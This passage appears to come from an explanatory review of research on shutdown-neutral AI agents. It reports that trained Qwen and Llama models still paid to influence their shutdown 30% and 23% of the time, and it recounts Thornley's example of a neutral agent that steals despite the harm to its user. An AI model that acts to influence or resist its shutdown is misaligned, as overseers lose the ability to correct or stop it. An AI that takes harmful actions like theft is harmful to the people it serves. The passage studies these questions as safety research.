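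The language models also faced a kind of choice absent from training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 to 0.30 | 0.59 to 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 to 0.23 | 0.53 to 0.00 |

The last column looks much better than the middle one because a model can choose to pay fairly often even if paying is never its most likely choice. Neutrality requires an agent never to pay for influence over shutdown. After training, the two models still paid 30% and 23% of the time on average, so they had learned something weaker than neutrality. The test measures only direct payments, not whether a model would buy a commitment before receiving news, which is where, in theory, a gain from trade remains.

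A high usefulness score doesn't rule out reckless behaviour either, because it measures performance given how long the agent runs before shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early, even though its user can then expect about $3 instead of $100.

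Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems perform worse. He thinks we need better evidence about how much AI systems resist shutdown before we can tell whether these solutions are worth the lost performance. Thornley replies to the stealing example that developers can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about avoiding crime. This works only if the agent stays neutral until they do, even when it can make commitments or change its own preferences.
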